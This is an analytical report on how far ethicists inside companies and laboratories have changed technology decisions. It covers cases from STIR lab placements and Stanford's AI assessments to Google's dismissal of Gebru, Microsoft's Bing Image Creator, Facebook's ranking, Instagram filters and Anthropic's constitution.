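Public protest explains more of the decisions on face recognition than ethics reviews do. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all announced limits within four days in June 2020, during the demonstrations that followed the murder of George Floyd. Three separate ethics panels are unlikely to have reached similar conclusions in the same week by coincidence. However, Microsoft had refused to sell the technology to the Californian agency at least a year earlier, so its reviewers or executives may already have had doubts, and the protests may then have led them to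 adopt a general policy. Google's 2018 decision also came during a public campaign against police use of the technology, just after the drone protests at the company.

Low commercial value probably made several refusals easier. Fever-detecting cameras were a minor line of business for IBM, and emotion reading was one feature of a much larger Microsoft service. The credit case is some evidence that reviewers can also win when more money is at stake, but no known review permanently stopped a major product. By late 2022, Google had reviewed LaMDA, the language model behind its first public chatbot, eleven times, and the public could try it only in a limited test. Google launched the chatbot a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The timing suggests that competition ended Google's caution, although the reviews may have improved the chatbot.

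Competition and government demand also best explain why Google ended its weapons pledge. Google cited global competition and national security in its announcement, and military AI had become a much bigger business by then. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes records, obtained through a lawsuit, of close ties between the military and Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

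Bill Foster, a US congressman, predicted this difficulty in the Reuters article. He said companies asked to give up profits for the good of society will ask about their shareholders and competitors, so he wanted regulation that binds every seller. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe thought truly independent and transparent company committees might work better than outside oversight, but did not consider them realistic.

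## What have ethicists changed by working alongside the people who build systems?

Review boards like Google's and Microsoft's usually see a plan after it has been made. Some ethicists instead work alongside scientists and engineers who are still deciding what to build. These ethicists have recorded many small changes, such as where a laboratory disposes of its waste, and a few changes to products that millions of people use. In most cases the builders already wanted the change or gave up little by making it, so it is hard to tell how much the ethicist contributed.

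### Questions at the laboratory bench

Erik Fisher, a science policy scholar at Arizona State University, led the best-documented set of placements, called Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR). *Midstream Modulation of Technology*, by Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham, explains the idea behind it. Funding decisions often come too early to steer a technology, because nobody yet knows what the research will produce, and regulation often comes too late. In between, scientists make many technical choices, and Fisher wanted to know whether a visitor who asked about those choices could affect them.

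The visitor usually spends about 12 weeks in the laboratory and meets each participating scientist once a week. *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration* (Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn, 2026) describes the four parts of each conversation: a decision the scientist has to make soon, the considerations that affect it, the alternatives, and the likely outcomes.

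In a hypothetical session, a chemist is choosing between two solvents based on price and purity. The visitor asks who else the choice affects, and she thinks of the technician who will breathe the fumes. When they return to the alternatives, she remembers a third solvent that costs more but evaporates less. The visitor must not propose the third solvent or tell her that the technician matters, because the method relies on questions and the scientist has to supply the values.

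These visitors don't quite fit the definition of an embedded ethicist, because the US National Science Foundation funded the project and the laboratories only hosted it. Some scientists were wary of them even though they had no decision rights, and their nicknames included "the politician" and "spies".

Fisher first tried the method on three graduate engineers at the University of Colorado in 2006. A summary of that study, *nanotechnology and society*, reports that he did not try to change their decisions, but one of the three changed several anyway. *Ethnographic invention* (2007), Fisher's paper on the experiment, notes that few empirical studies had shown that more reflective scientists work differently.

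### What changed in twenty laboratories

STIR then sent ten doctoral students into two laboratories each, usually in different countries. At first, the scientists often denied there was anything to discuss. "We don't really make decisions around here," one laboratory director told a visitor. Several weeks later, a participant in the same study exclaimed at the end of an exercise that this really was a decision.

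*STIR*, the project's annual report (Fisher and Guston, 2012), also describes changes in what people did. The most convincing example is from an environmental engineering laboratory that was putting nanomaterials in the municipal waste. The visitor, Bastien Miorin, discussed this with one of the researchers, who called the conversation "a waste of time" and dismissed the idea that the public might worry. Soon afterwards the same researcher stopped using the municipal waste and called a meeting to decide whether the material was hazardous. The group couldn't settle the question, so it is unclear where the material ended up. Miorin probably did cause the change, because the researcher had shown no wish to change before the conversation and had resisted the conversation itself.

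The other cases are weaker. In a biotechnology laboratory, Daan Schuurbiers asked critical questions about safety during a presentation, and after a heated debate several people started wearing lab coats again. One of them said afterwards that he had already been thinking he should wear his, even if it raised eyebrows, so Schuurbiers seems to have given him an occasion to do it.

In Britain, Paul Ellwood worked with a researcher who was testing whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates. The researcher switched from testing the wet part of the cycle to the dry part, where particles did stick. The switch had come up in an earlier session with Ellwood, but the researcher might have made it anyway because the wet tests had found nothing. A genetics laboratory group started a newsletter for patients after Shannon Conley led a discussion about responsible innovation.

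Eighteen months after one of Schuurbiers's studies, the laboratory's director reported that some of the changes had lasted and others had not. The director thought that a change lasted only if it was connected to what the graduate student wanted from the research. This is one person's impression, but it fits the other cases, and it suggests that changes that serve only outsiders are likely to disappear after the ethicist leaves.

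It is also hard to know how typical the successes are. Fisher and Guston reported on their own project and gave examples without counting the laboratories where nothing changed. The project had no comparison laboratories without a visitor. Scientists often change their methods, so over 12 weeks some changes would have followed a conversation by coincidence.

In a recent study, Yaddanapudi and colleagues found changes mainly in what people thought. They recruited five early-career researchers from a large German COVID-19 project, one of whom dropped out after five weeks for lack of time. At the start, one of the remaining four named only project partners and companies as having a stake in the work. By the end, this participant also included anyone in a public space, since the research could lead to better air purifiers. This may make a scientist more likely to consider the public later, but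 it is not yet a change in the technology. According to the founding paper, greater awareness is a precondition for change but might not lead to anything being done differently.

### The same method in companies

University scientists can often change an experiment without asking anyone. Company scientists have managers with commercial plans, so companies are a harder test.

*Midstream Modulation in Biotechnology Industry* (Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer, 2012) describes bringing the method to DSM, a Dutch science company that then had more than 22,000 employees. From late 2009, Flipse met weekly with five researchers who were developing a microbe to make a product from renewable materials and replace an oil-based version. Because commercial reasons mattered so much there, he added an economic perspective to the usual technical and social ones.

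The clearest result was that by January 2010 the lead geneticist had permission to present the group's work at a conference. The business department had previously stopped him because it didn't want to reveal the technology. After discussing this with Flipse, he decided to lobby to present the following year. He had at first argued that sharing results was good for science, but later argued that the company needed to convince the market that its process was unique and greener than its rival's.

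Flipse and colleagues present this as the geneticist learning to consider wider perspectives, and he may well have done so. But he had wanted to give the talk from the start. Flipse had also gone well beyond asking questions by raising the matter with the executives and the team leader. Either conversation could have changed their minds, or the project could have reached a stage where publicity was useful.

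Other participants did something similar. One looked for better arguments for a research method he favoured, and another gathered information on sustainability to persuade the business side to use a particular machine. The sessions seem to have helped researchers argue for what they already wanted. That is useful to them, and sometimes to the public, but an ethicist who wanted the company to stop doing something profitable would need a different kind of influence.

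Flipse and colleagues also measured awareness by comparing interviews from before and after the sessions. Beforehand, Flipse asked the geneticist whether he had been confronted with any ethical issues in the past year, and he said no. Afterwards, Flipse asked whether he could think of some ethical, social and legal aspects of his work, and he mentioned genetic modification. The second question is much easier to answer yes to, especially after ten weeks of talking about the subject. A better sign of success is that four of the five had expected the sessions to be an extra, but all five came to see them as part of their work.

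*Legislating the Laboratory?* (Phelps and Fisher, 2011) studied a much smaller firm, a Colorado nanomaterials company with seven staff. Phelps attended its weekly project meetings in 2009 and met two of its scientists individually. This analysis classified what influenced their decisions and was not designed to measure change.

Economic considerations far outweighed every other social consideration. Staff often discussed even environmental benefits as a way to raise money, and one researcher said, "We can raise money with green." They did care about safety, and every participant mentioned health, safety or the environment. When a new opportunity required hydrazine, a toxic chemical, one participant offered to ask the largest producer how to handle it safely. But staff rarely discussed who would gain power from a technology, or who would be left worse off by it, unless Phelps raised the question.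 An ethicist in such a company can therefore widen the discussion, but a start-up that needs customers to survive will probably still decide on commercial grounds.

### AI models in hospitals

Stanford Health Care, a Californian hospital group, assesses whether some proposed AI models are fair, useful and reliable before they reach patients. Ethicists look for ways the values of developers, clinicians and patients might conflict. Other staff simulate what would happen if the hospital used the model, project its costs, check whether the computer systems can support it, and plan how to monitor it.

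The simulation matters because an accurate model can still be of little use, and accuracy figures alone would not show this. If a model correctly flags 50 patients a day who need a follow-up call, but the hospital has only enough nurses to call ten, then 40 patients gain nothing and someone has to choose the ten fairly.

In 2024 Stanford's team reported on assessments of six models, each of which could affect between a few dozen and tens of thousands of patients a year. Two of the six had moved on to planning and implementation. Unlike Google's and Microsoft's totals, these figures include how many went ahead, but they don't show that the ethicists stopped the other four. A hospital may drop a model because it costs too much or nobody has time to install it, and some of the four may have gone ahead after the report. The ethics review was also only one part of each assessment, which gave the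 hospital practical information it needed as well.

In 2020, researchers at the Technical University of Munich proposed a separate approach, "embedded ethics", which places ethicists in the teams that develop medical AI. The ethicists join at the start of a project, attend the team's regular meetings and raise problems while the design is still easy to change. Unlike a STIR visitor, they may give their own analysis and recommend solutions. They may also interview the patients and clinicians who would use the system.

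Embedding ethicists in project teams is reasonable, because an ethics committee that first sees an AI system when it is finished is too late to affect most of the design. However, the projects' publications mostly describe how the ethicists worked and which issues they raised, with much less about what the engineers built differently as a result. An ethicist who belongs to the team may also come to share its hopes for the product, and a team that pays for its own ethicist can choose someone agreeable. Researchers could test the approach by recording each design before and after the ethicist's advice.

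### A governance officer studies his own company

*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) tracks what happened after an embedded ethicist gave advice at an AI start-up that makes software to support industrial workers. The company had about ten people in development and related roles. Jarvers was its AI governance officer as well as a researcher, so he was an embedded ethicist in the full sense, though his job centred on legal requirements. The company's products did not fall into the high-risk categories of the EU's AI Act, but its leaders wanted to prepare in case future ones did.

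In November 2025 Jarvers ran a 90-minute workshop for seven developers and a product owner, which was as much time as the leadership thought it could spare. He had reduced the relevant parts of the Act to 14 requirements. The staff wrote down what they already did about each one, suggested what to do next, and ranked the suggestions by impact and effort. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos then followed three of the resulting tasks for eight weeks.

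| Requirement | Work done | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep logs of what the AI does | About 32 hours | A working logging system, though it doesn't yet identify individual users |
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI | About 2 hours | No change to the product, because it already did this |
| Document how the system works | About 8 hours | Architecture diagrams whose value, apart from compliance, the developers called negligible |

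The logging system is the only one of these changes that affected how the company's software runs, and the team already wanted it. Developers had been relying on customers' incomplete descriptions of errors, and the logs let them trace what had gone wrong. Jarvers may have helped get it done sooner. When the work ran into trouble on the first day, the chief technology officer allowed only one more day because a customer was waiting for a delivery. If the developers had not finished in time, the logging system might have had to wait, even though everyone wanted it.

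The ranking shows that less popular requirements would probably have been neglected. Staff gave high scores to work that helped users or developers and low scores to formal risk management and technical documentation, which they saw as serving auditors. Outside auditors need that documentation because a company may be wrong about its own product, so a team that does only what it finds useful could neglect some of the most important checks.

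Several participants said the workshop had improved their view of regulation, and one no longer saw it so much as a "necessary evil". This is encouraging but weak evidence, because they answered immediately afterwards, in a survey that asked for their names and would be read by the colleague who had run the workshop. Seven of the eight also agreed that governance competes with product quality for time and resources. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos acknowledge that the change in attitude may not last.

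### Twitter's cropping algorithm

From 2018 Twitter used an algorithm to crop photographs in people's feeds. The algorithm, trained on records of where people look, predicted which point in a picture would attract the eye and kept the area around it. In September 2020 users began posting tall images with a white face at one end and a black face at the other, and the preview often showed the white one. Twitter replied that it had tested the system for bias before launch and found none. The following month it admitted that it should have examined the risks more carefully, and promised to rely less on automatic cropping.

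Twitter's ethics team, which Rumman Chowdhury led from early 2021, then tested the algorithm more thoroughly. Researchers sorted photographs of celebrities by race and gender and joined pictures from two groups into one image. They ran the algorithm many times on such pairs and recorded which person it selected. Parity would mean selecting each group equally often.

| Comparison | Group favoured | Difference from parity |
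|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 8% |
| Black and white people | White people | 4% |
| Black and white women | White women | 7% |
| Black and white men | White men | 2% |

They also tested a complaint that the algorithm focused on women's bodies, and did not find support for it. In each group, about three in every hundred pictures were cropped around something other than the head, usually a detail such as the number on a sports shirt.

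The gaps were smaller than the viral examples had suggested. But the algorithm picked only the highest-scoring point, so a tiny difference in score could cut one of the two people out of the preview. The researchers also argued that equal rates would not have solved the problem, because people should be able to decide how they appear. Chowdhury concluded in May 2021 that cropping decisions were best made by people.

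By then, Twitter had already begun showing most photographs uncropped in its phone apps. It began testing this in March and launched it in early May, about two weeks before it published the team's results. The executives may have seen the results earlier, but they had already promised in October 2020 to reduce automatic cropping, in response to users' complaints. The ethics team therefore helped with a change the company already intended to make. The team's measurements probably made it harder to keep a slightly adjusted algorithm instead, and its argument about choice gave the company a reason to drop the algorithm however large the gaps were.

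Twitter also lost little by making the change, since photographers had long disliked the crops and the company earned nothing from them directly. In August 2021 the team invited outsiders to look for further bias and paid for the best findings. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, showed that the model tended to give higher scores to faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. The team's own test had not covered age or weight, which is a good reason to let outsiders check an ethicist's work. Twitter disbanded most of the team in November 2022, but the old cropping system did not return.

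### Anthropic's philosophers

The AI company Anthropic employs philosophers to help decide how its model, Claude, should behave. Amanda Askell leads the work on Claude's character and was the main author of the constitution the company published in January 2026. Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, wrote parts of many sections. The constitution describes the values and character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and the company uses it in training.

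Anthropic's new constitution for Claude replaced a 2023 version that was mostly a list of short principles, some based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The new version is a long essay in which Anthropic explains its reasons. For example, Anthropic tells Claude to give priority to being safe and supporting human oversight during the current period of AI development, because imperfect training could give a model bad values without anyone noticing. It also tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately.

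Askell clearly shaped the constitution's content, which few ethicists can say of a major product. But Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, started the project with her in 2023, and the company had an obvious commercial interest in a model that behaves well, so she didn't have to persuade a reluctant company to write one. Publishing the new text also doesn't show how much it changed Claude's behaviour. The published constitution covers the general models Anthropic offers to the public, and the company says some specialised models don't fully fit it.

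Anthropic also hired Kyle Fish in 2024 to study model welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that deserve moral consideration. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the company tested the model's apparent preferences. Claude avoided harmful tasks and tended to end simulated conversations with abusive users when it could. In August 2025 Anthropic gave Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1, the ability to end such conversations in its consumer apps.

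Claude may end a conversation only when the user asks it to, or as a last resort when the user persists with abuse or harmful requests after several attempts to redirect them. It is not supposed to do this if someone may be at risk of harming themselves or others. The user can start a new conversation at once, or edit an earlier message and carry on from there. Anthropic expected almost nobody to notice the feature in normal use. It was still in place in January 2026, when the constitution described it as also available in Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

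Anthropic attributes the feature mainly to its welfare research, which is plausible, since few others at the company would have had reason to propose it on those grounds. But a company could want it for other reasons. Microsoft's Bing chatbot was already cutting off hostile conversations in 2023, and Anthropic itself mentioned safety benefits. Anthropic also admits that it doesn't know whether Claude has any moral status, and it was willing to act anyway because it had so little to lose. A better test of a welfare researcher's influence would be a recommendation to delay a profitable model, and no such recommendation is publicly known.

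Neither of the main cases has a label on the outcome scale. The start-up's logging system has none because Jarvers and the developers wanted the same thing, and Stanford's assessments have none because the published totals don't show which part of the assessment decided each case.

| Case | Outcome | Strength of evidence | Who probably started it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory stops putting nanomaterials in municipal waste | Changed | Moderate: the project's own account, with a reluctant participant | The visiting scholar |
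| Researchers wear lab coats again | Changed | Weak to moderate: one participant's explanation | The scholar, with at least one researcher already considering it |
| DSM allows a conference talk | Changed | Good on the result, weak on the cause: interviews recorded at the time | The researcher |
| Twitter drops automatic cropping of most photographs | Changed | Strong on the result, weaker on the cause | Users |
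| Anthropic replaces Claude's constitution | Changed | Strong on the text, weaker on Claude's behaviour | Company leaders and the philosopher together |
| Claude can end abusive conversations | Changed | Strong on the result, moderate on the cause: company's account | The welfare research |

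## When did companies overrule their own ethicists?

The clearest cases come from Google, Microsoft and Facebook between 2018 and 2022. In most, the staff's advice threatened something executives wanted to launch or expand. The evidence for these cases is often better than the evidence for refusals that companies announce, because leaked emails, internal slides and court filings show what people wrote at the time.

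Ethicists can fail to affect a decision in several ways. Managers may hear their advice and reject it, which is labelled "overruled" on the outcome scale, or decide without asking them, which is labelled "not consulted". A company may also define the ethicist's job so that the question falls outside it. The scale has no label for this third case, because "not consulted" applies only to questions within the ethicist's remit. This case is also the hardest to see from outside, since nobody rejects advice or breaks a rule.

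### Google and the paper on language models

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team of about a dozen researchers. The team had some influence on products. When its members noticed that Gmail's suggested replies tended to assume an engineer was a man, one of them raised the problem informally with an engineer on the project, and Gmail later stopped suggesting gendered pronouns.

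Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to interpret and produce language, were a more sensitive subject. Google already used one in its search engine, and MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) called them key to the company's business. In September 2020 about 40 employees met to discuss the technology's future. Two other responsible-AI teams attended, but nobody invited Gebru's team. Her team therefore counts as "not consulted", although Google heard from other ethics staff.

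Gebru, Mitchell and three colleagues then wrote a paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and one of Bender's students. They brought together known problems and reported no new experiments. The problems included the energy needed to train the models, the racist and sexist language in the training text, and the difficulty of documenting so much text. They called the models "stochastic parrots" because they thought the models repeated patterns of language without understanding them.

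In November a senior manager told Gebru to retract the paper within about a week. According to Fortune, Google would also have accepted removing its employees' names from the paper. Gebru described the meeting in an email to an internal group for women and their allies, which Platformer published in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. She had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it and sent a draft to more than 30 researchers. But she could not find out who had objected, and was told that her manager could only read her the criticisms from a confidential document.

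Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, gave the company's side in an email to staff. He wrote that the authors had given reviewers one day's notice when Google required two weeks, and had submitted the paper without waiting for a reply. He also objected that they had ignored newer research on making the models more efficient and less biased.

Gebru replied to the decision with conditions for staying, including that Google name everyone consulted about the paper. She said that if Google refused, she would agree on a date to leave. Google refused and ended her employment at once, in early December. Dean described this as accepting her resignation, and Gebru called it a firing. She had offered to leave, but Google set the date without negotiating, so "firing" seems closer to what happened.

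Dean's complaint about procedure has some merit, because the paper went to the conference before Google's wider review was complete. But Vice reports that someone at Google had approved it first, and Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said publicly that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. The complaint about missing research is weaker still, because authors can usually fix that by adding a few paragraphs, and the conference's reviewers accepted the paper.

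Commercial sensitivity probably played a part. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020) describes a review Google introduced that year and at least three cases in which it asked researchers not to cast its technology in a negative light. After Gebru left, Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, complained that company lawyers had altered another paper on language models to play down the problems it reported. Gebru had also clashed with managers over the treatment of women and Black employees. Other researchers say they could usually work through objections to a paper. Nobody outside Google knows exactly who made the decision or how much each of these reasons mattered.

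The paper came out in March 2021 without the names of the other three Google employees. Mitchell appears as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" in the published author list, which Language Log gives in *Stochastic parrots*. The dispute surely brought the paper many more readers.

The case counts as "overruled", and the events are well documented because emails from both sides survive. But the decision Google overruled was to publish research. The researchers are not known to have asked the company to hold back a particular product, so the case offers little evidence about whether they could have stopped one.

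### Margaret Mitchell's dismissal

After Gebru left, Mitchell used software to search emails for evidence that Google had discriminated against Gebru. Google locked Mitchell out of its network in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. In a statement to Axios, Google accused her of taking confidential business documents and other employees' private data (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021). Mitchell's lawyers said that Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (Kahn, 2021) reported that her union had already expressed concern about retaliation.

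Both accounts could be true, since Mitchell may have broken security rules and Google may have been less forgiving because of what she was looking for. Her dismissal has no label on the outcome scale because the decision concerned her conduct, not any advice she had given.

On the day it fired Mitchell, Google told staff that it had finished its inquiry into Gebru's departure, but it did not release the findings. According to NDTV, Dean apologised for how he had handled the matter, and Google said it would grade executives on workforce diversity. The day before, Google had put its responsible-AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak. Research managers also promised clearer rules for reviewing papers, including a questionnaire to assess each project's risks, according to a recording described in BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021). These changes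 might have prevented some of the quarrel over the paper, but none gave the ethics researchers a say in whether a language model should launch.

### Bing Image Creator and living artists

At Microsoft, the disagreement was about Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E model to turn written descriptions into pictures. The Ethics and Society team tested it in 2022 and found that a prompt containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as "painting", could produce images that were "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* quotes the team's memo.

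The team recommended that Microsoft stop users from entering the names of living artists. It also proposed a marketplace that would offer an artist's own work to anyone who searched for that artist. It argued that copying would harm artists and that their complaints would damage Microsoft's brand, presumably adding the second argument because it was more likely to persuade executives.

Microsoft launched the tool in a few countries that October. Employees told Platformer that the company had adopted neither measure. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns but did not say what it had changed, so both statements may be accurate. The two proposals count as "overruled" on moderately good evidence, though Microsoft may have narrowed the product in some other way.

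Microsoft gave no public reason for rejecting the proposals, but a leaked recording from the same month suggests one. John Montgomery, the vice-president responsible for the team, told its members that the chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. He was explaining why he had just cut the team from about 30 people at its peak to roughly seven. Microsoft closed the team the following March. The company had a lot to gain from speed, and later told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would be worth $2 billion a year.

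Blocking artists' names was feasible. In September 2023 OpenAI announced that its next image model, DALL-E 3, would decline requests for pictures in the style of a living artist. Microsoft briefly blocked the word "Disney" after people used its tool to imitate Disney's films, according to 404 Media's *Bing Generates Disney Logos, Definitely Won’t Incur Disney’s Wrath*. Blocking names would have reduced the copying but not ended it, because users can describe a style without naming anyone. The marketplace was a much bigger request because it required Microsoft to build a new business and sign up the artists.

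Shane Jones, an engineer outside the ethics staff, later had a similar experience with the same tool, by then called Copilot Designer. He found that the prompt "car accident" sometimes produced sexualised images of women. Fortune (2024) reports that Microsoft first told him to take his findings to OpenAI, and that after he posted a letter about them on LinkedIn, Microsoft's lawyers demanded that he delete it. In March 2024 he wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission and spoke to the press. Within days Microsoft blocked several of the prompts he had complained about.

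### What Facebook's responsible-AI team was not asked to do

Facebook set up its team in April 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, to examine how its algorithms affected society. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who led it, had built much of the machine learning behind the company's advertising and news feed. For *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, Hao (2021) followed the team for months and interviewed Quiñonero repeatedly, as well as executives and former employees.

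The five founding members considered a wide range of projects, including one to detect comments that expressed extreme views and hide them unless a reader clicked to see them. Some members hoped the team would eventually be able to stop AI projects that broke its guidelines. But the team received little money, and former employees told Hao that it was hard to win support for work that did not help Facebook grow.

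That August, President Trump and other Republicans accused social media companies of suppressing conservative opinions. Three weeks later Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, met Quiñonero for the first time since the team's creation and asked about bias in the models that moderate posts. By the end of the meeting, bias was the team's top priority. The team received more staff and money, and built Fairness Flow, a tool that checks whether a model works equally well for different groups of people.

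The work was useful because Facebook had thousands of models and had checked almost none of them for bias. A few months later, the US government accused the company of showing housing advertisements according to race. But nobody asked the team to work on how Facebook's recommendations spread misinformation. A system could pass a fairness test while recommending an extremist group to everyone equally.

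Even within its remit, the team could only advise. Product teams did not have to use Fairness Flow, and Facebook still tied their pay to growth and to how much people used the site. The team's guidelines said that a fair model would flag more posts from whichever group, conservatives or liberals, posted more misinformation. Facebook's policy staff had used the opposite definition of fairness. A former researcher told Hao that policy staff once blocked a model that detected medical misinformation because it affected conservatives more, and demanded a change that would have made it useless. Facebook would not comment on the record about this.

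Facebook denied that it had focused on bias to protect its growth, and told Hao that it spread the work on misinformation among the teams with the right expertise. Hao concluded that no team had a mandate to change the recommendation systems to reduce misinformation. That seems too strong, because documents leaked later in 2021 show other staff proposing such changes. But the evidence supports the narrower claim that the team created to study the algorithms' effects on society did not work on their best-known harm. Quiñonero himself told Hao that it was other teams' job.

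### What Facebook's researchers found about ranking

In 2016 Monica Lee, a Facebook researcher, reported that 64 per cent of people who joined extremist groups did so because the company's tools had recommended the groups. In 2017 the chief product officer set up a task force on polarisation. It found that reducing polarisation would also reduce engagement, and it proposed remedies such as recommending a wider variety of groups. Facebook did not adopt most of the proposals, and the task force disbanded.

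A former researcher told Hao about a similar proposal for people who tended to post or read melancholy material. Facebook's models could draw them into increasingly negative posts, so the researcher's team wanted the company to stop ranking posts for these users by engagement alone. Leaders hesitated, and employees learned to drop such projects. Facebook said it could find no record of this proposal, so the researcher is the only source for this account.

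An internal Facebook note from April 2020 is stronger evidence. Facebook's ranking system boosted posts that seemed likely to spread through long chains of sharing, and the company's researchers had linked this boost to false and divisive material. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, suggested removing the boost more widely. After meeting Zuckerberg, she wrote in the note to colleagues that he was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if it materially reduced the user interactions that Facebook wanted to increase. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave the note to *The Wall Street Journal*, which published parts of it in September 2021. The case counts as "overruled", although most of the people involved were researchers and product managers rather than ethicists.

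### Instagram and teenagers

Haugen also released slides about Instagram, which Facebook owns. In the best-known finding, 32 per cent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook pointed out that most girls with such concerns reported no effect or an improvement, and that girls struggling with any of the other 11 problems in the study, such as loneliness, more often said Instagram helped. This is a reasonable correction to headlines implying that Instagram harms one in three girls. But all of these answers, including the reassuring ones, show what teenagers believed about Instagram's effects, which may differ from its actual effects.

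The company took some account of this research. Instagram let users hide like counts on posts in 2021 and began moving teenagers into more restricted accounts in 2024. A dispute about face filters is better evidence of an executive rejecting advice.

In 2019 Instagram temporarily banned filters that imitate the effects of cosmetic surgery. Margaret Gould Stewart, the vice-president for product design and responsible innovation, wanted to make the ban permanent to protect young users. According to a Massachusetts lawsuit unsealed in November 2023, Zuckerberg vetoed a permanent ban in April 2020, writing that there was clear demand for the filters and that he had seen no data showing harm. Stewart replied that she would support the decision but, for the record, thought it was wrong given the risks.

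This is the most complete example of an ethicist being overruled at any of these companies, because the filing quotes both a senior person responsible for ethical questions and the chief executive, including the reason he gave. The quotations come from the state's case against the company, so they may leave out messages that helped its defence. The company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, responded that it still bans filters that directly promote cosmetic surgery. Zuckerberg defended the decision when he testified in Los Angeles in February 2026, saying it let people express themselves.

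Another filing, which became public in November 2025, concerns a 2020 study in which Meta's researchers asked some people to stop using Facebook for a week. These people then reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The school districts suing Meta allege that it ended the project and kept the results private because they were unfavourable. Meta says the method was flawed. This objection is plausible, because participants knew they had given up Facebook and may have expected to feel better. If Meta doubted the result for this reason, it could have paid for a better study.

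### Advertisements in ChatGPT

Zoë Hitzig, an economist, spent two years at OpenAI helping to shape how it built and priced its models. City AM's *Should we be worried that AI's referees are leaving the pitch?* describes her job as covering ethics and policy questions. She resigned on 9 February 2026, the day OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT (Edwards, 2026, *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path*).

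Hitzig explained her decision in *The New York Times*. People had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had no hidden purpose, and she worried that advertisers could use this information to manipulate them. She did not object to advertising in general, and according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), she accepted that the models are expensive to run.

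OpenAI promised to label advertisements, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not show conversations to advertisers. Hitzig expected the first version to follow these rules but feared that later ones would not, because OpenAI was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*). She suggested having business customers subsidise other users, or giving an independent body real power over how OpenAI uses people's data.

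Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended advertising as a way to bring AI to people who cannot afford a subscription, according to Entrepreneur Loop's *OpenAI Faces Mounting Criticism as ChatGPT Introduces Advertising*. That is a real benefit, and Hitzig's proposed subsidy would provide it only if business customers paid enough.

It isn't publicly known whether Hitzig advised against the advertisements while OpenAI was still deciding, or whether anyone asked for her opinion. The case therefore has no label, though it is often described as an ethicist losing an argument. Her prediction is also hard to test soon, because she expected the advertisements to follow the rules in their first year.

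| Case | What went wrong for the ethics staff | Outcome | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google discusses language models without Gebru's team, 2020 | Advice not sought | Not consulted | Moderate: insiders' accounts |
| Google demands the withdrawal of the paper, 2020 | Advice rejected | Overruled | Good on events, weak on motive |
| Microsoft launches Bing Image Creator, 2022 | Advice rejected | Overruled on two proposals | Moderate to good: quoted memo and unnamed employees |
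| Facebook's responsible-AI team does not work on misinformation, 2018–21 | Remit excluded the question | No label | Good: team leader's own account |
| Facebook keeps most of its boost for widely shared posts, 2020 | Advice rejected | Overruled | Good: note written at the time |
| Instagram allows cosmetic surgery filters, 2020 | Advice rejected | Overruled | Good: messages quoted in a lawsuit |
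| OpenAI tests advertisements in ChatGPT, 2026 | Unclear | No label | Strong on the resignation; no public record of her advice |

### Does being overruled show that the ethicist was right?

In defense of these decisions, managers can reasonably say that their job is to weigh an ethicist's concern against other things that matter, including the benefits to users and the company's survival. An ethicist who concentrates on one kind of harm may give too little weight to the rest. "You don't have the view that I have," Montgomery told the Microsoft employee who asked him to reconsider cutting the team. Ethicists also disagree among themselves. When Croak took over Google's teams, she asked, "Whose definition of fairness, or safety, are we going to use?" Managers who always followed their ethicists' advice would be giving them control of the company, unless the ethicists had learned to ask for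 very little.

The overruled staff may also have been mistaken. Facebook's researchers believed that ranking posts by engagement made people more polarised. In an experiment run with Meta's cooperation around the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues (2023) showed some users posts in chronological order for three months. These users spent less time on Facebook, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Three months may be too short to undo years of use, and Facebook had temporary measures against misinformation at the time, so Facebook's researchers could still be right. But Zuckerberg was not obviously wrong to doubt that changing the ranking would help.

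The reply is most convincing in the case of the filters. Stewart made her case, Zuckerberg considered it and gave reasons, and the two disagreed about how much evidence of harm a company should need before it restricts what people can do. Even there, he was not a neutral judge, because the company gained from the filters' popularity while any harm fell on teenagers. Asking for data on harm is fair only if the company is willing to collect it and accept an unwelcome answer.

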